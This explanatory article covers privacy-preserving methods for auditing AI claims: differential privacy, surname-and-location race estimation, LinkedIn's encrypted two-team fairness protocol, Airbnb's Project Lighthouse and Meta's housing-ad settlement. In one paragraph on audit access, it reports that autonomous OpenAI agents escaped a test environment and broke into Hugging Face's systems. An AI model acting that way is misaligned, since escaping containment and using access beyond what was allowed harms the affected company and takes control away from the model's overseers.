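# Privacy-Preserving Assessment of AI Trustworthiness: Checking a System's Claims Without Exposing User Data

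## What checking a claim reveals, and to whom

Privacy-preserving assessment tests claims about an AI system while limiting what anyone learns about the people whose data the test uses. A claim here is a statement that evidence can support or refute, such as "approval rates differ by less than 5 points between groups", but not "our AI is responsible". Most of the evidence consists of records about people (what they applied for, what the model decided, which group they belong to, what happened afterwards), which privacy law requires companies to protect.

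The methods come from cryptography, official statistics and the computer science of data privacy, and most of them predate today's AI systems. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave them a common vocabulary. The testing is usually called an audit, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard, a regulation or an ethical guideline. Audits often lack this independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that nearly 75% took an internal approach, and linked this to limits on outsiders' access to datasets and models.

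### Who wants what hidden

An assessment involves three parties. The provider runs the system and makes the claim. The auditor, who may work inside or outside the provider, tests the claim. The data subjects are the people whose records the system or the test uses, and they seldom take part in the assessment.

Providers want to keep their models from rivals. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software library for confidential fairness tests, gives another reason to restrict access. A model can memorise examples from its training data, so handing it over, or even letting an outsider query it, can leak the records of people who have nothing to do with the audit. The auditor may also have data to protect. In the paper's standard case, a bank or hospital wants to test a model on its own customers or patients before buying it, without sending their details to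 the seller. Sometimes neither side has the necessary data. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, mentions the case where another organisation holds the demographic information about the provider's users.

Data subjects want to hide different things from different people. A loan applicant has told the lender her income but perhaps not her race, and she may want to keep both from an auditor or a newspaper reader.

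A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month involved all these interests. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). During the proceedings, an expert appointed by a Vienna court found that, to understand the score and check the explanation, CK would need the firm's formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy against disclosing anything more,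 and the list contained other people's scores.

### User privacy and trade secrecy

Providers tend to cite user privacy and their own commercial interests together. In a statement to the US Senate, Trask listed privacy, security, trade secrets, legal concerns and competitiveness as platforms' reasons for keeping data inside their own facilities, and called the concerns legitimate. *Privacy Pretexts* (Van Loo, 2022), however, argues that firms invoke their customers' privacy to escape competition and accountability. For instance, financial institutions under investigation have cited it to justify withholding files from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator that is supposed to protect those same customers. Van Loo concedes "an element of truth" to such arguments, so an auditor cannot simply dismiss them.

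Under EU law, a trade secret is information that people in the relevant trade do not generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The harm comes when a competitor learns it, so it is usually enough to show it only to a few people who are bound to confidentiality. EU law lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a limited number of people for this purpose. The provider can also give up secrecy whenever it likes.

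A provider is not free to give up its customers' privacy, and even one person reading a customer's records can cause harm. A confidentiality agreement helps protect a formula, but it does little for an applicant whose neighbour works at the audit firm. Blurring the applicants' records protects them but leaves the formula as exposed as before.

According to the Court's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This prevents blanket refusals, but the authority or court must still read all the material.

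Without such a referee, a provider can greatly limit an inquiry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report, whether it was a user's private conversation or an embarrassing engineering decision. As *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out, other industries also have intellectual property to protect, yet their auditors still get access.

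### The data behind each kind of claim

How much personal data a test needs depends on the claim, and the words providers often use are too vague to determine the amount. "Fair", for example, has several definitions, and the same model can meet one and fail another.

The plainest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. Write f(x) for the model's decision on person x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and A for the person's group. Then

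gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

where E stands for the average, so that each term is simply a group's approval rate. To compute it an auditor needs the decisions and everyone's group, and nothing else.

A different measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who deserved approval, such as borrowers who would have repaid. In a demonstration by Pentyala and colleagues, a model gave the favourable label to 24% of men and 19% of women, a demographic parity gap of 0.05. Among people whose true label was favourable, the rates were 39.9% and 40%. A provider using equal opportunity and a critic using demographic parity could honestly disagree about whether that model is fair, so the claim has to name its measure before anyone tests it.

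| Claim | What the auditor measures | Data the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (demographic parity) | Gap in approval rates | Decisions; each person's group |
| Fairness (equal opportunity) | Gap in approval rates among the deserving | Decisions; groups; true outcomes |
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that prove correct | Predictions; true outcomes; groups too, if the claim covers each group |
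| Robustness | How far results change on altered or unusual inputs | Realistic inputs; a way to run the model on changed copies |
| Data governance | Whether the provider collects, uses and deletes data as promised | Training data, logs and deletion records, or traces of them in the model's behaviour |

True outcomes are harder to get than they appear in the table. A lender learns only whether the people it lent to repay, so it has no repayment data for those it refused. Group membership is even harder to get, because many providers have never asked for it and would face legal trouble if they did.

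Removing names and sensitive fields from the records before the auditor sees them may not protect users, because people have traced such records back to individuals. It can also make the test unreliable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that anonymised data can mask disparities, and that auditors can miss significant ones when their data does not match what the deployed system uses.

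### Inputs, results and honesty

Any test of this kind raises three separate questions: who sees the inputs, what the published result reveals, and how anyone knows the computation was done honestly. A method can fully answer one question without addressing the others, which is the most common source of confusion in this field.

Trask and colleagues say a system has "structured transparency" to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an old example, where everyone learns the count without learning how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, since it clears a bag without revealing the contents. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with the example of a letter.

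- **Input privacy** means that people can process information without seeing it. The envelope does this for the postal service. In an audit, secure computation can do it by splitting the data into encrypted pieces that are meaningless singly; trusted hardware is another route.
- **Output privacy** means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. The letter-writer achieves it by leaving sensitive matters out.
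- **Input verification** shows that the information came from the right source, as a signature does. Without it, a lender could feed the test a flattering selection of applications.
- **Output verification** shows that the processing was what the parties agreed. In the letter this is the wax seal. In an audit it means evidence that the right program ran on the right model, for which zero-knowledge proofs are one tool.
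- **Flow governance** settles who may change the arrangement later. For the letter it is a safe with a combination that only the recipient knows. For an audit it decides whether an auditor who got permission to compute an approval gap in March can ask for incomes in April.

The question about inputs concerns input privacy, the question about results concerns output privacy, and the question about honesty requires both input and output verification. Flow governance applies to all three questions.

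In the paper's words, privacy "exists in tension with verification", partly because of what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. A doorman only needs to know whether a guest is old enough, but a birth date cut out of a driving licence proves nothing, so the guest shows the whole card, including the address. Similarly, CK wanted to know whether an explanation was true, but the only proof on offer included strangers' credit scores. Giving all the information to a trusted overseer helps, but it adds another party who could misuse it, and somebody then has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, and the Court's referee is an example.

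They argue that the tension is weaker in the digital world than on paper. Cryptography can prove a single attribute without revealing the rest of the card, and they suggest that outside auditors could check a credit-scoring algorithm for fairness without making the algorithm public. They also concede that the tools don't prevent misuse. A company could train a model on users' behaviour with every record encrypted and still use what it learned to manipulate them.

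### How two harmless totals expose one person

A total over thousands of people can still reveal something about one of them. Because such totals look safe, output privacy is the part that people most often underrate. *Differential Privacy*, an introduction for non-specialists (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives an example. In March, a professor with access to a university's records publishes an article reporting that 202 of its 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, a colleague who has not read that article reports 201 such students in a class of 3,004. A student reads both articles and works out from the difference that one person has left and that this person's family earns over $350,000. She asks around and learns that a student named John dropped out at the end of March, so she now knows that his family earns more than that amount.

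Neither professor published anything about an individual or could have seen the problem by inspecting their own figure. A rule against reporting on small groups would not have helped, since both totals covered more than 3,000 people. An audit that reports approval counts every month creates the same risk whenever a single applicant joins or leaves.

Suppose instead that the university answers such queries only through a portal that adds a little random noise. The first professor gets 204 and the second gets 199. Both articles are still roughly right about the class, but the student who subtracts one number from the other now gets five and can't reliably infer anything about John.

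### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which researchers introduced in 2006, turns this idea into a definition. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST, state it as follows. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

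Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it, and the same limit applies in reverse. Epsilon (ε) measures the strength of this guarantee. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which provides almost no guarantee. Suppose a snoop knows every record except John's and thinks there is a 50% chance that John's family is rich. At ε = 1, seeing a result could make the snoop at most 73% sure that the family is rich.

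Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments use values up to 20, but in experiments the upper end of that range has not always protected people in practice. Privacy losses also add up across analyses of the same data, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Someone therefore has to track the total against a limit, often called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries once it is reached.

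Differential privacy promises less than the word "privacy" suggests. If a study finds that red wine raises the risk of a cancer, Ellen learns something about her friend John's health because she knows how much he drinks. She would have learned it even if John had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not count it as a breach. It also protects people, not companies, so a published approval gap can embarrass a lender at any ε. It does not show whether the lender computed the gap from its real decisions.

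### What the noise costs: a lender's approval gap

*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) stresses that differential privacy is a requirement, not an algorithm. Many procedures meet it. The simplest for counts is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number drawn from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The curve's width is the largest change one person can make to the answer, divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the width is 1 and the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is √2, about 1.4. The curve falls away at exactly the rate the definition requires, so when one person's data shifts its centre, its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

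Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants in one group and 240 of 500 in another. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.48, so the demographic parity gap is 0.12. Suppose also that the group sizes are public and only the decisions need protection. Each applicant belongs to one group and affects only one count, so the lender can add noise to both counts and use a total privacy budget of only ε = 1.

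Noise of 1.4 on a count of 500 people changes that group's rate by about 0.003, and the noise from both groups combined changes the gap by about 0.004. Ordinary sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having seen these 1,000 applicants and not some other 1,000, is about 0.03 here, so protecting privacy makes the measured gap only slightly less accurate. Customer privacy would therefore be a poor reason for a lender not to publish its gap.

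The effect of the noise grows quickly as groups shrink. In a group of 20, the same noise moves the approval rate by about 0.07, more than half of the gap the auditor was looking for. Sampling error also grows, but more slowly. Cutting a group to a quarter of its size doubles the sampling error and quadruples the effect of the noise. For a group of 20 with an approval rate of 0.60, the sampling error is about 0.11, and the noise adds nearly a fifth to the total error. At 500 people, it adds less than 1%. A stricter ε of 0.1 would multiply the noise by ten, which would move the large groups' gap by 0.04 and make the small group's rate meaningless.

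Noise also helps a dishonest provider hide small changes to its figures, because an auditor who sees only the published figures can no longer reproduce them exactly. In a group of 500 people, the provider could shift the approval rate by only a few thousandths without being detected, but in a group of 20 it could add an approval or two and nobody could distinguish the change from noise.

Near and Darais find the same pattern in US census data for a single district in Massachusetts. At ε = 1, the margin of error for the count of American Indian residents was larger than the count itself, so the noise could have erased the group from the table, while it barely changed the counts for larger groups. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, adds that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise. Marginalised groups are often small, so this problem affects fairness audits where their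 results matter most. An auditor can pool several months of applications, which delays the answer, or accept a larger ε, which weakens privacy protection for the people who are easiest to identify.

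## LinkedIn: measuring racial disparities without recording anyone's race

LinkedIn uses AI to recommend jobs, rank members in recruiters' searches and order members' feeds. It has publicly committed to doing this without "causing or amplifying unfair bias". Testing that claim for race requires comparing how the systems treat members of different races, but LinkedIn does not know the race of most of its members. Only about 6% of US members have reported it, in a voluntary survey called Self-ID, and they are not a random sample.

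LinkedIn measures racial disparities with a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE). The system estimates race from surnames and addresses, and uses encryption to keep the estimates separate from the data on how the AI treated each person. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain et al., 2024) sets out the design. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He et al., 2026) describes the version now in use and reports tests of two ranking systems.

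### Design rules and rejected alternatives

The team decided that LinkedIn should never assign a race to a member. It would only compute probabilities, anew for each test, then encrypt them immediately and delete them afterwards. It would use as little personal data as possible, and members could opt out. A 90% probability of being Asian is nearly a label, so the protection depends largely on deleting the probabilities.

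These rules excluded several simpler designs. Inferring race from the affiliations that members express on the site would have been unreliable, and it would have meant assigning people a race. The team also tried to correct the Self-ID survey statistically, by adjusting for which kinds of members tend to respond. The corrected estimates got the direction of the disparities right but not their size, and every new AI system would have needed its own correction.

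Another option was to copy all the data to one isolated place and analyse it there, but that would have meant storing the very records LinkedIn did not want. Adding random errors to the survey answers before storing them would have left LinkedIn with a permanent table listing some members under a deliberately false race. The team also ruled out encrypting everything with a method that allows any calculation, because it would have been too slow.

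### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It came from research on healthcare disparities and spread to lending, redistricting and advertising, where Meta uses it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major US car-loan company.

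The method works because Americans of different races tend to have different surnames and live in different places. LinkedIn uses six racial and ethnic categories and two sets of public tables from the 2010 census. One shows the racial make-up of the people who share each common surname. The other shows what share of each racial group lives in each ZIP code area. Bayes' theorem combines them:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ [Pr(r′ | s) × Pr(g | r′)]

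Here r is the race, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all six categories r′.

Suppose there are only two groups, and that 70% of people with a given surname are white and 30% are Black. One ZIP code area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 6 in 10,000 of its Black residents. For someone with that surname in that area, multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black (the 10,000s cancel out). Dividing each by the total of 2.5 gives a 28% probability that the person is white and a 72% probability that the person is Black, although white was more likely based on the surname alone. Badrinarayanan and colleagues illustrate how strongly location can affect the result with a table of invented people, in which a Johnson in ZIP code 00603, in Puerto Rico, has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

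Multiplying the two clues is correct only if surname and location are independent among people of the same race, which is often false. For example, Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. Broad categories make the problem worse, because "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian and Korean descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

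The census tables also have errors. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula et al., 2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname tables leave out names with fewer than 100 bearers, which removes many minority surnames. Other researchers have found that BISG is less accurate for younger people, possibly because the tables are old. The six categories also don't include one for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added one in 2024, but its agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

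Despite these problems, BISG's probabilities are fairly accurate on average across the whole population, so of the people it rates as 72% likely to be Black, roughly 72% are. But accurate probabilities of race do not guarantee an accurate estimate of a disparity.

### How probabilities can distort a disparity

There are two common ways to turn the probabilities into a comparison between groups. An auditor can label each person with the most likely race and then compare groups as usual. Or the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so that someone who is 72% likely to be Black counts as 0.72 of a Black person and 0.28 of a white one. The weighted average for group j is

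μ(j) = Σ Pr(Rᵢ = j) × vᵢ / Σ Pr(Rᵢ = j)

where Rᵢ is the race of person i, and vᵢ is that person's result, such as 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. LinkedIn uses weights, partly because labels would break its own rule.

Both methods can give the wrong answer. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a lender has 200 applicants in two neighbourhoods, and the auditor can estimate race only from the neighbourhood.

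| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 80% approved | 30 applicants, 70% approved |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 30% approved | 70 applicants, 20% approved |

The lender approves 65 of the 100 applicants in group A and 35 of the 100 in group B, so the true gap is 30 percentage points. An auditor who uses labels puts everyone in the richer neighbourhood into group A and everyone in the poorer one into group B, and estimates approval rates of 77% and 23%, a gap of 54 points. An auditor who uses weights estimates 60.8% and 39.2%, a gap of 21.6 points.

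The labels exaggerate the gap because they treat the whole difference between a rich and a poor neighbourhood as a difference between races. The weights understate it because all the residents of a neighbourhood get the same weights. This hides the ten-point difference between neighbours of different races, which an auditor looking for discrimination would most want to see.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the error in the weighted rate for group u is

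−E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

where A is the person's true group, Y is the outcome and Z is the information used to guess the group. The covariance measures how far belonging to group u goes together with a good outcome among people who look the same to the auditor. In the example it is 0.021 in both neighbourhoods for group A, which makes up half the applicants, so the estimate for group A is 0.042 (4.2 points) too low. The estimate for group B is 4.2 points too high. If neighbours of different races did equally well, the error would be zero. If group B did better than its neighbours, the weights would exaggerate the gap.

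Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. When they guessed race from location alone, labels overstated the racial gaps in approval and weights understated them. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) tested BISG on North Carolina's voter records, which include race. The weighted method put the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when it was actually 54.6. The paper's own method came much closer, at 48.5, but it assumes that a surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name.

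The weighted method measures an algorithm's disparities accurately if the race estimate accounts for all the information the algorithm uses. LinkedIn's estimate uses only a surname and a ZIP code, and a system that ranks professionals usually uses much more. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose surname and location fit no particular group count almost equally towards every group, which pulls measured disparities towards zero.

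### Adding random errors to the survey answers

Each PPRE test involves two teams at LinkedIn. The testing team, which works on responsible AI, prepares the race probabilities. The product team runs the AI system and has data on how it treated each member. The teams use secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

The testing team starts with the Self-ID answers. It protects them with randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965 to help survey researchers get honest answers to embarrassing questions. The team keeps each answer with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories at random, so that no single record is certain to be true. With six categories, the probability of keeping the true answer is

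e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

where ε measures the strength of the differential privacy guarantee. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, the team keeps an answer with probability 90/95, or 94.7%, and changes it 5.3% of the time. At ε = 1 it would keep only 35%.

This is weak protection by itself. If 10% of respondents are Black, someone who sees "Black" in an altered record can still be about 91% sure that it was the person's real answer. LinkedIn also doesn't store the altered answers, so each test presumably introduces new errors, and the privacy losses would then add up across tests. Osoba and colleagues concede that an epsilon of 4.5 is high for a guarantee used on its own, and present it as one of several protections.

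The team then combines the altered answers with the BISG estimates. A survey answer would stand out because it gives one category a probability of 1. To hide it, the team lowers every probability above 0.825 to a random value below that and spreads the difference over the other categories. This reduces accuracy somewhat, since a member who reported being Black now counts as at most 0.825 of a Black member.

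### Matching members without revealing them

The two teams now have to match their records for each member without showing each other who is in them. They use commutative encryption, in which two parties can each add a layer and get the same result whichever party goes first.

In a toy version, suppose a member's ID corresponds to the number 5, and the secret keys are 3 for the testing team and 7 for the product team. To encrypt a number, a team raises it to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The testing team turns 5 into 10, and the product team turns that 10 into 14. In the opposite order, the product team turns 5 into 17, and the testing team turns that 17 into 14. Both routes end at 14, so the teams can recognise the same member without seeing the ID. The real system uses numbers so large that working backwards is not feasible.

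The exchange goes as follows:

1. The testing team encrypts its member IDs with its own key and the race probabilities with a separate key. It sends both to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It cannot read the race probabilities.
3. The product team encrypts its own list of member IDs and their test results, and sends these too.
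4. The testing team adds its layer to the product team's IDs. Both lists now have two layers, so it can match the rows and then delete the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities in the matched rows. It now has nameless probabilities next to test results that it cannot read.

### Calculating averages on encrypted results

To calculate the weighted averages, the testing team has to multiply and add results that it cannot see. Additive homomorphic encryption lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, and only the product team has the key to read it.

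For example, suppose three members have probabilities of being Black of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the testing team scales these to weights of 8, 3 and 1. The members' test results are 1, 0 and 1. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's weight and adds the products, which gives an encrypted 9 (8 + 0 + 1). It then repeats the calculation with an encrypted 1 in place of each result to get the total of the weights, an encrypted 12.

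The average is 9 divided by 12, but this kind of encryption does not allow division. The testing team therefore multiplies both totals by a random number, say 7, and sends them to the product team, which decrypts them as 63 and 84. Dividing 63 by 84 gives 0.75, the correct average, and the product team never learns the original totals. The encryption also does not allow sorting or comparing numbers, so the product team does any ranking before it encrypts its data.

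To measure uncertainty, the teams repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the matched rows. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each group.

| | Testing team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Member IDs and race probabilities | Member IDs and test results |
| Sees during the test | Race probabilities without IDs; encrypted results | Encrypted race probabilities |
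| Learns at the end | Nothing more, unless LinkedIn wants this team to get the averages instead | The average for each racial group |

Neither team ever has a readable record that links a member's ID, race probabilities and test result. The probabilities carry no names, but they are not fully anonymous. A rare surname in a particular ZIP code can produce a distinctive set of six probabilities. By recalculating them, the testing team might discover that a certain member was in the test, though not that member's result. Badrinarayanan and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities encrypted throughout as future work.

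The system adds no noise to the final averages, so comparing two tests on almost the same members could expose one person, just as two totals exposed John's family income. LinkedIn relies on internal rules to prevent this. Each new measurement needs approval, the data must cover a minimum number of people, and a product team may not repeat a test with only a few records changed.

### Validation

Osoba and colleagues first checked that the encrypted calculation gives correct answers. They ran the whole system on artificial data for 40,000 searches, with known differences between neighbouring positions in the rankings. All nine results were within 0.0003 of the true values. For example, a difference of 0.1200 came out as 0.1202. The test shows that the arithmetic works, but it could not detect the bias that weighting causes, because the artificial race probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes.

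They also compared BISG's estimates with the Self-ID answers. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Using first names in place of location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the standard method. The comparison covers only people who chose to answer the survey.

Self-ID respondents also appear far more likely than US members overall to hold senior roles. In a random sample of US members, PPRE's method estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. Among Self-ID respondents, the figures were 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between white and Black members was similar in the two groups, at 1.4 and 1.2 points.

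### Two ranking systems

The first production test covered a system that ranks members. It used the Listwise Outcome Test, which compares pairs of people in neighbouring positions. If members of one group often appear just above members of another group who later prove more relevant, the system is probably ranking the second group too low. To have enough pairs, the team merged the six categories into two: Black, Hispanic and Native American members, and everyone else. The team found no statistically significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions and rated the system as having low bias. Within the merged group, though, a disadvantage for Black members could cancel out an advantage for Hispanic members.

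In the second test, LinkedIn checked whether a system that recommends items to members gives all groups equally good recommendations. It measured quality with NDCG, a standard score for how close a ranking comes to the best possible order. The 96% confidence intervals for all six groups overlapped, so LinkedIn again reported low bias.

Oddly, every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because the PPRE test left out people outside the US and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. The measure, as they define it, should flag any group that falls too far below the overall average, but they based their rating on the overlap between groups and treated the shortfall as context.

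Overlapping confidence intervals are also weak evidence of equal treatment. The difference between two independent, equally precise estimates has to be about 40% larger to separate their intervals than to be statistically significant in a direct test. The weights, the capped probabilities and the altered survey answers also tend to make any real disparity look smaller. The intervals reflect only sampling uncertainty, not errors in BISG. The results are therefore consistent with fair systems, but also with disparities that the method could easily miss. Osoba and colleagues do not publish the groups' scores or intervals for either system, so readers cannot judge how large a disparity the tests could have detected.

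### What it costs to run

The encryption is reasonably fast. In benchmarks by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, matching and processing two datasets of a million records each took about 8 minutes on a modest share of LinkedIn's computing cluster, and two datasets of 20 million took less than an hour. Resampling multiplies the work of adding up encrypted results by about 1,000, but many machines can split that work.

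Engineering was the larger burden. Osoba and colleagues say that testing and debugging a system split between two parties took at least ten times as much work as for a comparable system run by one. Many of the bugs came from how the two sides exchanged data, so testing either side alone could not find them.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb faced a similar problem when guests reported that hosts had rejected them because of their race. In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse to measure this discrimination in the US. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Airbnb sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside research partner, whose staff judge what race each guest appears to be. Perceived race is a sensible measure here because hosts discriminate based on what they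 perceive. Airbnb considered BISG but found it too inaccurate for this purpose.

Before the partner's judgements come back, Airbnb removes the guests' IDs and blurs their booking histories until each one matches several others. For example, it might record 1.5 rejections for both a guest with one and a guest with two. This is k-anonymity, where k is the minimum number of matching records. If everyone in a matching set has the same perceived race, the history would still reveal it, so Airbnb changes one entry at random. It deletes the data after 30 days. In simulations, the blurring increased the smallest effect an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20% at moderate values of k. Airbnb can offset this with larger samples.

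Unlike LinkedIn, Airbnb published its figures. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Fortune (2022) reported that these rates came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), so the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Airbnb attributes part of the drop to changes that let more guests book without a host's approval. The drawback of Airbnb's method is that strangers look at guests' photos and record each guest's perceived race, which LinkedIn's rules would forbid.

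### The Census Bureau's demonstration

*Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), from the US Census Bureau's xD team, shows how two separate agencies could run such a test when one knows people's race and the other has an AI model to test. They use Private Join and Compute, a free Google tool that combines the same two kinds of encryption as PPRE. The model's owner marks each correct prediction with a 1 and each wrong one with a 0. For each racial group, the tool reports how many people appear in both datasets (N) and how many of them have a correct prediction (K). The model's accuracy for that group is K/N.

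If the Census Bureau supplied the data, auditors could use self-reported race instead of guessing it from surnames. The team hopes the Bureau will eventually offer this as a service, but so far the team has built only a demonstration with public data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) says the aim was to show what was possible, not to build the best system. The results are exact, so someone could compare repeated tests to learn about individuals. Google warns that the tool is secure only if both sides follow the rules.

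### Both teams work for LinkedIn

In the Census Bureau's design, the organisation that knows people's race is independent of the one whose model is being tested, whereas LinkedIn's two teams answer to the same management. The encryption stops an employee on one team from reading the other team's data, but it cannot stop the company from telling them to share their keys or to keep records they are supposed to delete.

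PPRE also does nothing to show outsiders that the results are true. LinkedIn chose which systems to test and which results to publish, and it does not name the two systems. The product team supplied the data about its own system, and the protocol would not reveal whether it had left out unfavourable cases. Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper worked at LinkedIn when they did the research. Members have good reason to believe that the test exposed little about them, but they have to take LinkedIn's word that it found low bias.

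## Meta: a court-ordered review of housing ads based on noisy totals

In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US government, and a federal court made the settlement binding. This left Meta less free to decide how to test its housing ads than LinkedIn was with its own tests. The two sides agreed on a fairness measure and numerical targets, and an outside reviewer checked every four months whether Meta had met the targets. Meta added random noise to the totals the reviewer used, to protect its users' privacy.

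### The settlement

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in ads. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the government alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude users by protected traits such as race. It also alleged that Meta offered a tool that relied partly on those traits to find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and that Meta used algorithms that relied partly on the same traits to select who in an advertiser's chosen audience would see an ad. The Clearinghouse calls the case the first in which the US government challenged algorithmic bias under the Act.

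The last allegation concerns ad delivery, which advertisers do not control. A landlord may target an ad at everyone in a city, but Meta shows it to the people it expects to respond, so the ad can still reach mostly people of one race.

Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, stopped using the similar-audience tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The VRS had to bring the mix of people who saw a housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Meta launched the system in January 2023 and announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend it to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

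### Comparing who saw an ad with who could have

An ad's eligible audience consists of all users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. For each group g, the measure compares two shares:

eligible ratio(g) = impressions of all ads seen by eligible users in g ÷ impressions of all ads seen by all eligible users

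delivery ratio(g) = impressions of this ad seen by users in g ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio covers the past 30 days and gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose an audience has 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads in that time and 1,000 women who each saw 200. The eligible ratio is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, although the audience is half male and half female.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

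variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g) |

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the delivered mix to match the eligible mix, which differs from its usual meaning in statistics. If an ad's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, and both eligible ratios are 0.5, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For every 1,000 impressions, 100 would have to go to men instead of women.

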